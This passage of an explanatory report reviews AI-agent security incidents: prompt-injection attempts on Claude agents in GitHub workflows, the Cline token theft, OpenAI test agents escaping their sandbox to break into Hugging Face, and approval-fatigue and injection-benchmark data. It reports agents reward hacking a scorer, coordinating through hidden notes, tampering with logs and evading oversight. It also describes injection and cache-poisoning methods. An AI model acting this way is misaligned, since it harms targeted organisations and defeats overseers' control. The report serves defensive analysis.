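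Sharma's account describes two defences that held at ambient-code, Claude's refusal and the limits on its permissions, although he concludes that the refusal was the only one that held in the whole campaign. ambient-code had limited Claude to viewing pull requests, commenting on them and listing issues, so even a hijacked Claude could not have edited the README or saved anything to the project. It could still have posted the false approval as a comment, and a maintainer who trusted the comment might have merged the attacker's file. Every later Claude session on the project would then have loaded that file. At Datadog, according to Hamsen and colleagues, a hijacked agent could not have reached sensitive secrets or put code into the repository.

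Claude's four refusals are weak evidence that it would refuse a fifth time. Hamsen and colleagues cite an estimate from the documentation of Claude Opus 4.6 that an attacker who gets 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of a successful injection. The figure for the older Sonnet 4.5 is 40.7%. hackerbot-claw stopped after two attempts on each project.

### Was hackerbot-claw autonomous?

The four attempts on Claude are the only known part of the campaign that could count as AI-on-AI attacks in the strict sense. The other workflows ran ordinary scripts, so attacks on them were not attacks on an AI system. The attempts on Claude relied on deceiving the model, and they required no action from anyone at Datadog or ambient-code because a new issue or pull request started the agent. Whether they qualify therefore depends on whether an AI system was behind them.

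The main evidence that the campaign was autonomous is the account's own description of itself. According to its README, it worked from an index of nine classes of flaw with 47 subtypes, and it scanned projects, verified the flaws and attacked them without help. Robinson (2026), in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, a warning from the Open Source Security Foundation, calls the campaign autonomous but gives no evidence. Genkin (2026), in *hackerbot-claw Operation Review*, written for the security company Upwind, calls it "a fully autonomous exploitation engine" and says no person was needed for each attack. Genkin also suspects that a penetration tester, someone who breaks into systems to test their security, was behind it. Both could be true if a tester built the bot and left it running.

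Genkin adds that the account's profile had a list of successful attacks that updated automatically after each one. This is evidence of automation, but a simple script could have updated the list.

The attacker seems to have understood what it read, because it fitted its method to each project's workflow and changed its approach after failures. CodeWall's agent had behaved similarly at Jack & Jill. But a skilled person could have done all of this too, including making six attempts in 18 hours or two in 18 minutes. Whoever ran the account also had reasons to exaggerate the AI's role, since an AI attacker gets more attention and perhaps more donations. Anthropic's records might show how much the AI did, but none of these reports cites them. It seems likely that a language model did much of the work, but it is quite uncertain whether it chose the targets or decided what to say to Claude.

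### The compromise of Cline

Cline is an AI coding assistant that developers have installed more than five million times. In December 2025 its maintainers set up a Claude agent to sort new GitHub issues, as Datadog had done. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by posting an issue, and the agent could run any command on the machine it used. Rizwan (2026) admits in *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, that this in effect gave every GitHub user a command line.

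*Clinejection* describes how Khan found the flaw later that month. The workflow copied the title of each issue straight into Claude's instructions. Khan wrote a title that looked like an error message and told Claude to install a helper tool before continuing with the issue. Installing the tool ran his code before Claude could inspect it. In tests on a copy of the project, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instruction every time, though Khan doesn't say how many tests he ran.

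Claude refused at Datadog and ambient-code but not here. The difference may come from the model, since ambient-code used the newer Sonnet 4.6. It may also come from the wording. hackerbot-claw openly told Datadog's agent to abandon its instructions, while Khan asked for a routine step towards finishing the job Claude already had. EchoLeak's email similarly got past Microsoft's classifier by sounding like normal business.

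The agent couldn't publish a new version of Cline because its workflow had limited permissions. But that workflow shared a cache, where GitHub stores files for reuse, with workflows that had more permissions. An attacker who controlled the agent could fill the cache with more than 10 GB of junk, which would make GitHub delete the older files, and then put altered files in their place. At around 2 a.m. UTC, the workflow that built Cline's nightly test version would load the altered files and run the attacker's code. That workflow held the tokens for publishing the test version, and the same tokens could publish the main version.

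An attacker would therefore have needed only to open one GitHub issue and wait. The attack had recently become easier because, in November 2025, GitHub began clearing overfull caches immediately instead of once every 24 hours.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and followed up three times, but got no useful answer. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes. By then someone else had probably used the flaw. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly builds had failed in an unusual way that matched the traces left by a tool Khan had published for attacking caches. On 10 February someone emailed Khan anonymously to say they had working Cline credentials. Cline replied that it had replaced all its credentials, but it had deleted the wrong token for npm, the service from which developers install JavaScript software, and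 the exposed one still worked.

On 17 February someone used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, the agent that AgentWorm was built to infect. This version stayed available for about eight hours. The rest of the program was unchanged, and OpenClaw isn't malicious. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the overall impact was low, in part because the installation didn't start OpenClaw's background service. An attacker could have used the same token to deliver malware to everyone who installed that version.

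The thief likely came in through the Claude agent, but this is unproven. Khan calls it the most obvious path but says he can't be sure. Rizwan explains what an attacker could have done through the agent, without stating that this one did. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the method, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says the thief "reportedly" used this route. A newsletter article, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, is more definite, attributing the theft to a bug hunter who came across Khan's test before he published it.

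If that is right, Cline is a real case of a zero-click attack compromising an AI agent. The agent started as soon as the issue appeared, so nobody at Cline had to prompt it. The attacker deceived a model and then exploited ordinary weaknesses in the surrounding software. It was probably not an AI-on-AI attack, because nothing in these accounts suggests that an AI system directed it. The compromising "agent" in the newsletter's title is the Claude agent that the attacker had hijacked.

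Cline and ambient-code both made the mistake of letting any GitHub user start an agent, though the two agents could do different things once started. Cline has since removed its agent. Cline says that any replacement will have read-only access and no command line, and that workflows with publishing credentials no longer use the cache. It has also replaced its permanent npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a particular workflow run.

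### Websites aimed at AI agents

An attacker can also set up a malicious website and wait for AI agents to visit. The security company Zscaler has reported campaigns that use websites aimed at agents. In Zscaler's own test, four of 26 models made the payment that the attack was designed to obtain.

A browsing agent could reach such a site while carrying out an ordinary request, which would make the attack zero-click in the broad sense. The attack depends on deceiving the model and needs an agent that can spend money without asking. A person could easily have written the page. Four in 26 is about 15% of the models, but that figure doesn't measure how many real agents have visited these sites or how much money anyone has lost.

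### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

The best evidence of an AI attacker comes from OpenAI, which discovered that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face runs a site for sharing AI models and datasets.

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and had put the agents in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in a service that the sandboxes shared. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and had never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

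The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold material related to their tasks. They began with Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed on the internet. On 11 July one agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal internal files while processing it, and the files contained more credentials. Agents then used another flaw in the same processing system to run their own commands. In less than 13 hours they went from running code in one place to controlling several of Hugging Face's clusters, or groups of connected machines. They sent orders to the compromised machines through a public Hugging Face dataset, which the machines checked every five seconds.

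The agents also got into Hugging Face's private code. They changed one repository and triggered a CI workflow by opening a draft pull request, much as hackerbot-claw had done at other projects. The change never reached Hugging Face's products. On OpenAI's own systems, the agents replaced a trusted file in a cache with one of their own so that a test machine would run it, a method similar to the suspected attack on Cline. OpenAI found no sign that any machine ran the file.

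*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Hugging Face's summary of its investigation, which recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appear to be connected to ExploitGym or a related test, CyberGym. OpenAI's report adds that the agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* says most of the work happened on a single day.

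The attack on Hugging Face required no action by anyone at the company. AI systems chose the target and the methods, and exploited flaws in ordinary data-processing software. They did not deceive any Hugging Face model, so the incident doesn't meet the strict definition of an AI-on-AI attack, even though Hugging Face is an AI company.

### Why the agents attacked, and how they affected one another

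No person had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the companies and outside investigators differ somewhat on why the agents did it. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to steal the solutions to the test. OpenAI also describes agents looking for answers online, and thinks impossible tasks were part of the cause. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

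OpenAI also traces the behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely later. OpenAI found that such cheating increased over the training runs that produced the research model.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on a total of six days' study of the agents' behaviour at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) says that the agents found a universal way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. On this account, stealing the answers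 was not the main aim. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the reconstructed motive was to learn how the scorer worked.

About 1,200 agents took part in these efforts, although each was supposed to be working alone. They communicated by leaving notes in the shared service. According to noze, they left more than 70,000 messages, and 700 agents joined the attack.

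OpenAI lists the messages among the causes of the incident because they led other agents away from their assigned goals. This effect on other agents is closer to one AI system compromising another than anything that happened on Hugging Face's servers. On 10 July, an agent posted 14 Hugging Face credentials on the board, where agents in later tests could find them. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and code left by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access to the shared service.

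The agents that wrote this material don't seem to have intended it as prompt injection, and the agents that read it had their own reasons to cheat. But the text spread from agent to agent much as in AgentWorm and in Zha and Wang's experiments, although in this case no one had designed a worm.

These agents were less restrained than those that OpenAI's customers use. In preliminary tests that OpenAI ran after the incident, the standard instructions and software from Codex, its coding product, cut the rate at which agents compromised systems outside their task by more than 99 percent. An attacker who controls a model would have no reason to keep such restraints.

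### How the two companies discovered the same attack

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says a language model helped detect the intrusion by sorting through security alerts. The attack spread over a weekend. Hugging Face later changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the response had been slower than the company wanted. The company also closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and informed the police. According to noze, the agents' last action came after Hugging Face's security team cut off network access.

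Hugging Face also used language models to analyse the attack, and this took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it was confident that the attacker was an autonomous system of agents, but it didn't know which model they used or who ran them.

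OpenAI had received several warnings before the attack. In late May an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents crashed the shared service by overloading it, and the next day OpenAI found that they had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The activity that led to the Hugging Face breach began a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some of these signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI explained that the people in charge of incident response hadn't understood what the messages between agents meant.

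On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, another alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. It found Hugging Face credentials among their files, and on 20 July it asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in (Willison, 2026). Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack.

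OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July, eight days after the agents' last recorded action at Hugging Face. By then it had stopped the ExploitGym tests and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model.

The attribution is much firmer than for hackerbot-claw because the attacker's and victim's records match. The details of the agents' behaviour are less certain. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined were spoofed. OpenAI says that agents tried to tamper with their records, but that none of the attempts it saw changed the logs its monitors use. The outside investigators took no payment, and they write that, apart from what their report notes, OpenAI withheld nothing important to their conclusions. But OpenAI defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July, which leaves out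 the warnings in May and June.

Responsibility for the incident remains unsettled, even though it is known whose agents carried it out. Schneier asks why the US government isn't prosecuting OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the incident to the Morris worm, another experiment that got out of control.

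## Speed and the human decision loop

OpenAI's staff saw their agents misbehaving in May and June 2026, and the break-in at Hugging Face still ran for days in July. People often blame failures like this on speed, but only some AI attacks move too fast for people to stop. In other cases, a person had plenty of time but no authority to intervene, or was asked to approve the action and did so.

### How the person drops out

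Often no one has to approve an action before it runs. The furniture shop's agent answers email on a timer, and Datadog's workflow ran a stranger's command 17 seconds after the pull request. The workflow had no approval step, so the command would have run even if the workflow had taken an hour to start.

A company with an approval step can hand it to a model or switch it off. Claude Code, for example, traditionally asked before running a command, but users could write rules to let certain commands through. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which permits nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed.

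A person can also approve an action without seeing what matters about it. A permission prompt in the Friendly Fire attack would have shown only a script for checking security, so reading the prompt more carefully would have helped little.

Finally, the question or warning may come too late. Datadog's first alert came after the command had run. Anyone who supervises several agents at once risks the same problem. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who runs three or four Claude Code sessions in parallel and checks in when he needs to. This puts him on the loop, but he goes back to approving steps himself when the work affects other teams.

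A faster security team helps only when warnings arrive late. Where no approval step exists, adding one helps if the approver considers each request before answering.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the company put the rate at 97%. Anthropic thinks many users approve by reflex. The rate alone can't show that, because most commands an agent proposes are harmless and an attentive user would approve them too. Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual requests. But users may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as its being a clumsy way to build a feature.

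Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic, through a research vendor, paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

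The decline is consistent with fatigue. But even early in a session, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command, so most of the problem existed before they had much time to get tired.

The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so a developer working on her employer's live database might read more carefully than they did. But the commands in the experiment looked dangerous, whereas a competent attacker would disguise them. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was making its automatic mode the default for individual and team subscribers. Still, the result fits what Microsoft's red team has seen with other products.

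### Handing the approval to a model

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the automatic mode in March 2026. Fixed rules allow actions that Anthropic considers low-risk, such as reading files and editing the project's own code. A classifier built on a language model checks the rest. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with a bias towards blocking, and then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged.

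The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. The text of a poisoned README therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and a hijacked agent can't influence it with explanations.

The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers had also been given, or 89%. The testers had caught six of the 116 it missed. A person checking the classifier's decisions would have added very little, at least if that person was also approving everything else. Someone who saw only a few doubtful cases a day might do better, but the experiment didn't test that.

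The classifier did somewhat worse on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, missing 17% of them, according to Anthropic. In the cases it missed, it usually identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's history. An attacker could exploit this weakness by making the harmful step look like part of the task, as Friendly Fire did.

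Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to run 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But on average only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed, so almost none would have succeeded even without the classifier. The effect of approval by a model is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% when its auto-review was on, a reduction of more than two-thirds. OpenAI has since released a newer version of auto-review.

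Real sessions showed a similar pattern, though this evidence is less reliable. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and because users chose their mode, the two groups may have been doing different work.

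If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and prompts the user. In a run with no user present, it shuts the process down. Shutting down makes sense for the furniture shop at three in the morning, when a request for approval might go unanswered until nine.

### How long break-ins take

Most figures on the speed of break-ins come from companies that sell protection against them. CrowdStrike sells software that detects intrusions, and its *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) extends the data in CrowdStrike (2026) to June 2026. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) comes from Mandiant, a part of Google Cloud that companies hire to investigate attacks. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) draws on more than 750 investigations by the company's response team. All three companies see only attacks that somebody noticed, mostly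 at their own customers.

| What the figure measures | Latest figure | Earlier figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First access to first move to another machine | 29 minutes on average, 27 seconds at the fastest | About 48 minutes on average | CrowdStrike |
| First access to hand-off to a second criminal group | 22 seconds (median) | More than 8 hours | Kutscher |
| First access to data theft, fastest quarter of cases | 72 minutes | 285 minutes | Palo Alto Networks |
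| First access to detection | 14 days (median) | 11 days | Kutscher |
| Release of a patch to exploitation of the flaw | −7 days (mean) | | Kutscher |
| Release of sample attack code to exploitation | 88% within 48 hours | | CrowdStrike |

The first row shows what security companies call breakout time, which IBTimes UK's *Cyberattack Breakout in Just 27 Seconds?* defines as the time between an attacker's first access and the first move to other machines on the network. CrowdStrike's average covers only financially motivated criminals. The 72-minute figure also covers only some attacks. Palo Alto Networks calls them "the fastest cases", and KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) specifies the fastest 25%, so most victims had longer.

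Kutscher attributes the hand-off figure to closer cooperation between criminal groups rather than to automation. One group breaks in and another carries out the ransomware attack. The first group used to pass on the access later, but now it often installs the second group's malware during the break-in, so little is left to do at the hand-off.

The negative figure means that, on average, attackers exploited flaws a week before a patch existed. No company could have avoided those attacks by patching faster. But the figure is a mean, so a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months could pull it well below zero.

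The 88% is a share of the exploitation CrowdStrike observed in the first half of 2026, so it doesn't mean that attackers exploit 88% of flaws within two days. Some of the early activity may not be hostile. After a researcher published attack code for a Linux flaw in April, CrowdStrike (2026) found that about 94% of the first day's events were tests based on that code. It also found a group linked to Belarus using the flaw just over 20 hours after disclosure.

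None of these headline figures covers the time from detection to containment, which would be the most direct measure of how quickly people respond. Datadog took 11 hours to go from an alert to a merged fix, but one incident at one company can't show how quickly the industry responds.

### How much of the speed comes from AI

CrowdStrike links the fall in breakout time to AI but doesn't measure how much AI contributed. It reports an 89% rise in attacks by groups that use AI, which doesn't show how much time AI saved them. Palo Alto Networks says attackers use AI for reconnaissance, phishing and scripting, but it doesn't estimate how much of the speedup is due to AI either. Both companies sell AI-based defences, so they benefit if customers believe that only AI can keep up with AI.

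Kutscher, who is more sceptical, writes that Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI", and that most successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures. Even CrowdStrike says the rush to exploit new flaws began before frontier AI models, though it expects them to speed it up further.

Some of the speed comes from stolen logins and doesn't require AI. An intruder with a working password doesn't have to exploit a software flaw to get in. Identity weaknesses played a material part in nearly 90% of Palo Alto Networks' investigations. A criminal group that CrowdStrike calls SNARKY SPIDER tricked people over the phone into giving it access, and in one case stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account.

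Later comparisons will be harder to interpret. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) notes that CrowdStrike's threat-hunting reports used to count only intrusions in which a person was working at a keyboard, but the latest one adds automated attacks. Even an ordinary script can be very fast, so a shorter average in a future edition could partly reflect this change. The 2025 figures are also weak evidence about the much stronger models that followed.

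### GTG-1002 and the decisions people kept

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates AI's share of the work in one campaign. In September 2025 the company found that a group it calls GTG-1002, and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, was using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. A handful of the attacks succeeded. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and broke the campaign into small tasks that each looked harmless.

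Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the number, pace and pattern of requests, but doesn't publish the calculation. Requests came several times a second at peak. The human operators chose the targets and decided when to move from exploring a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen credentials to go further, and which data to take.

In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes.

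These times suggest that the main gain was saved labour. A person who spends ten minutes on a task that takes Claude four hours can supervise many attacks at once. The operators still had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes invented them. It reported having credentials that didn't work and presented public information as a secret discovery.

The operators had a better approval system than many of Claude Code's ordinary users. They answered a few important questions, each with a summary of the findings, while a developer might get hundreds of prompts a day about individual commands. The attack also had to wait for the operators' decisions at certain points, which could delay it if an operator was asleep. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face ten months later had no operator, so they avoided these delays.

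GTG-1002 targeted ordinary organisations, so its campaign wasn't strictly an AI-on-AI attack. The attacking AI is the only AI system known to have been deceived.

### When an infection spreads and when it dies out

Reaction time matters most when an attack spreads, because each hour of delay can cause more damage than the last. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) shows how quickly an infection would move through a large group of agents and what would stop it.

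The agents chat in pairs, and in each round one agent asks questions and the other answers. The questioner chooses a picture from its album and shows it to its partner, which keeps a copy. The attacker plants a slightly altered picture designed to make agents choose it over the others and produce harmful text when they see it.

If c is the share of agents that carry the picture, then

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc.

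Here t is time in chat rounds, β is the chance that an infected questioner passes the picture to a clean partner, and γ is the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. The product c(1 − c) is the chance that a pair consists of an infected questioner and a clean answerer. The equation divides by 2 because N agents have only N/2 conversations per round. The last term subtracts the agents that recover.

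At the start c is tiny, so 1 − c is almost 1 and the equation becomes roughly

dc/dt ≈ (β/2 − γ)c.

The infection grows if β is greater than 2γ and dies out otherwise. When it grows, the share of agents infected levels off at 1 − 2γ/β. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, for example, three-quarters of the agents would end up infected at any one time.

Infecting a much larger group of agents takes surprisingly little extra time. Gu and colleagues calculate that if every exposure infects and no agent recovers, reaching a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than reaching a million. Their equation treats time as continuous, so counting round by round gives a different figure, 17, but this doesn't change the conclusion.

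The researchers also simulated the attack. In a group of 256 agents, 90% had produced the harmful text at least once after about 16 rounds. In a group of a million, almost all had done so before round 32. To save computing time, the researchers planted the picture in 1,024 agents in the million-agent run, although the paper presents the infection as starting with a single agent. By their formula, starting with one would have added about 14 rounds even in the ideal case.

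The simulation is a poor guide to how today's agents would behave. It mainly used LLaVA-1.5, a small and long-outdated model, and the researchers had optimized the picture against the models they attacked. An ordinary written injection infected no agents in the same setting. The picture could also pass from album to album unchanged, whereas the text in AgentWorm's chat messages could not spread without being reworded.

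The equation's threshold shows how fast defenders need to be. If β is 0.6, the infection dies out as long as defenders clean at least 30% of the infected agents in each round, even if they miss the rest. A small team might manage that if the agents talk once a day, but only an automatic system could if they talk once a minute.

### Ten generations of a worm

A simpler calculation gives a feel for the numbers. Suppose each infected agent contacts three others, and the worm takes hold in 63% of them, which was AgentWorm's overall success rate in the laboratory. Each infected agent then infects

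3 × 0.63 = 1.89

others on average. Starting from one agent, there are 1.89 new infections in the first generation, about 3.6 in the second and 1.89¹⁰, or about 580, in the tenth. The total by then is about 1,230 infected agents.

At a success rate of 30%, each infected agent infects only 0.9 others on average. The tenth generation then averages 0.35 new infections, and the outbreak dies out after reaching an average of ten agents, including the first.

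Suppose an infected agent sends its three messages five minutes after it becomes infected, the same interval at which AgentForger's rogue agent checked for new orders. The tenth generation would arrive after 50 minutes. If the company cut off all messages between agents just after the fifth generation, at 25 minutes, about 50 agents would be infected instead of 1,230. If the agents exchanged messages only once a day, ten generations would take ten days, and even a slow security team would have a chance to stop the spread.

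The calculation assumes that every contact is with an agent the worm hasn't reached before, that all agents are equally vulnerable, that the text doesn't degrade and that nobody cleans up. Most of these assumptions make the worm look more dangerous than it would be. The furniture shop's agent mostly writes to the same few suppliers, so it would soon be writing to agents that were already infected. The results are also averages, and individual outbreaks would vary by chance. Even at 63%, about 7% of outbreaks would die out because the first few attempts happened to fail.

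The 63% is also an average. The most resistant model in the AgentWorm tests had a rate of 40%, which gives 1.2 infections per agent and about six in the tenth generation. The researchers' most specific written warning reduced the rate to 37%, which gives 1.11 per agent and fewer than three in the tenth generation. That warning still fails to protect an individual agent more than a third of the time, but across a network it could reduce new infections from hundreds to a handful.

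### Are people too slow?

Employees of two security companies drew different lessons from the Hugging Face break-in. Werner of Trend Micro argues in *When the attacker has no human left to catch* that defences built around the hours or days a human intruder needs won't hold against an agent that does the same work in minutes. McKerchar of Sophos writes in *When the "attacker" is an AI agent* that it matters "surprisingly little" whether a person or an AI is behind an attack. The agents used the same methods as human intruders, and existing detection systems caught them.

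McKerchar and Werner disagree less than they seem to, because McKerchar is mainly discussing what triggers an alarm and Werner is discussing how much time remains afterward. McKerchar accepts that AI makes attacks faster. The agents took hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems, so a person who received the alerts promptly would have had time to intervene.

When an attack goes unnoticed for weeks, the failure is in detection, and a team that can respond in one minute can't help until someone alerts it. The median time to detection in Mandiant's data rose from 11 to 14 days in 2025, while the breakout time in CrowdStrike's data fell. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to long-term espionage and to North Korean IT workers, and says intruders often hid on network devices that most monitoring doesn't cover. The median for espionage cases was 122 days. Some intruders using one piece of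 malware stayed for nearly 400 days, while many companies delete their logs after 90 days.

Even when a company records the evidence, people may not put it together. After attacks, Palo Alto Networks often found signs of them in the victims' logs. During the attacks, the victims' staff had been trying to combine data from separate systems, and many organisations had 50 or more security products. OpenAI had a related problem in June, when staff investigated an alarm about its agents and let the test continue.

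McKerchar considers stealth the more important open question. He points out that models have no public collection of stealth techniques to learn from, and that training on coding tasks doesn't reward them for avoiding detection. But he also describes an attacker who used a dozen AI agents to look for ways past detection software. The agents produced nearly 80 modules, testing more than 70 techniques, in days rather than weeks. This is a reason to doubt that the signals used to detect the Hugging Face agents will stay reliable.

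The claim that people are too slow is strongest when the attacker's command runs before the first alert, as it did at Datadog. Having more people watch the alerts wouldn't have changed that. The limits that Datadog's staff had put on the workflow well before the attack did help.

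## Tests of defences that limit a hijacked agent

Limits like Datadog's don't depend on anyone noticing an alert. A company can defend against malicious instructions by choosing a model that usually refuses them, or by restricting the agent so that obeying them does little harm. Refusal is easier to measure, and several AI companies now publish their measurements.

### How often current models give in

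The 21.7% estimate that Hamsen and colleagues quoted for Claude Opus 4.6 is a rough guide, because an attacker's chances depend heavily on what the agent is doing. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts on the same model failed in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's extra safeguards.

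Newer models do much better. Anthropic gives results for Claude Opus 5 in its July 2026 system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. The table shows how many test scenarios an attacker broke at least once with the model's extended thinking on.

| What the agent was doing | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 23 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
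| Operating a computer | 200 | 7 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 81 of 129 | 71 of 129 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The safeguards in the first two rows are probes that inspect a tool's output before the model acts on it. In the browsing test, auto mode added its classifier for outgoing actions, so an attack had to get past both the probes and the classifier. The probes showed no benefit in Mythos 5's coding scenarios, where attackers broke eight without them and 11 with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

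Mythos 5 resisted attacks in coding better than Opus 5 did, but attackers succeeded in more than half of Mythos 5's browsing scenarios. A company choosing a model for a browser agent would learn little from the coding result.

The attacker in the coding test was Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and runs public contests in attacking them. In 200 tries at each of 40 scenarios, about 45 of its 8,000 attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, or 0.56%. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the share of scenarios broken at least once would be

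1 − (1 − 0.0056)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67,

or about 27 of the 40. Shade broke only 13, so its successes were concentrated in a few weak spots. A company can't tell from the average whether its own agent resembles one of the 13 or one of the 27 that held.

Anthropic considers these tests easier for the attacker than a real attack would be, because the attacker can practise on the exact scenarios and try many times without anyone noticing. But Shade was refined against earlier models before Anthropic used it on the new ones, so an attacker who refined each attempt against Opus 5 itself might do better.

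Comparisons between companies are harder because each chooses its own tests. VentureBeat found that Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 with Gray Swan's tools and its own browsing test, while OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 with an internal evaluation of connectors to other services. Gray Swan's injection benchmark gives a common measure, the chance that at least one of 15 attacks from its contests works. In Anthropic's system card, this chance is 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

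Those figures are already dated, as Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which went online in late 2026, publishes results for newer models. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the success rate within 15 attacks was 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. Gray Swan has since moved to version 2.0 of the benchmark, so Argon's 2.3% isn't necessarily worse than Opus 5's 2.0%.

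The weakest models are far more vulnerable than these. Attacks succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64.7%. Earlier models from both families carried AgentWorm in the laboratory. A worm that would stall among Gemini or Claude agents might therefore still spread well among agents that run on Nemotron or Kimi models.

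Gray Swan says that it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings. It also supplies the attack tool that Anthropic uses, and it developed 12 of the tracker's tests with Nvidia. Nvidia's model came last for prompt injection, so Gray Swan doesn't seem to have favoured its partner in that ranking.

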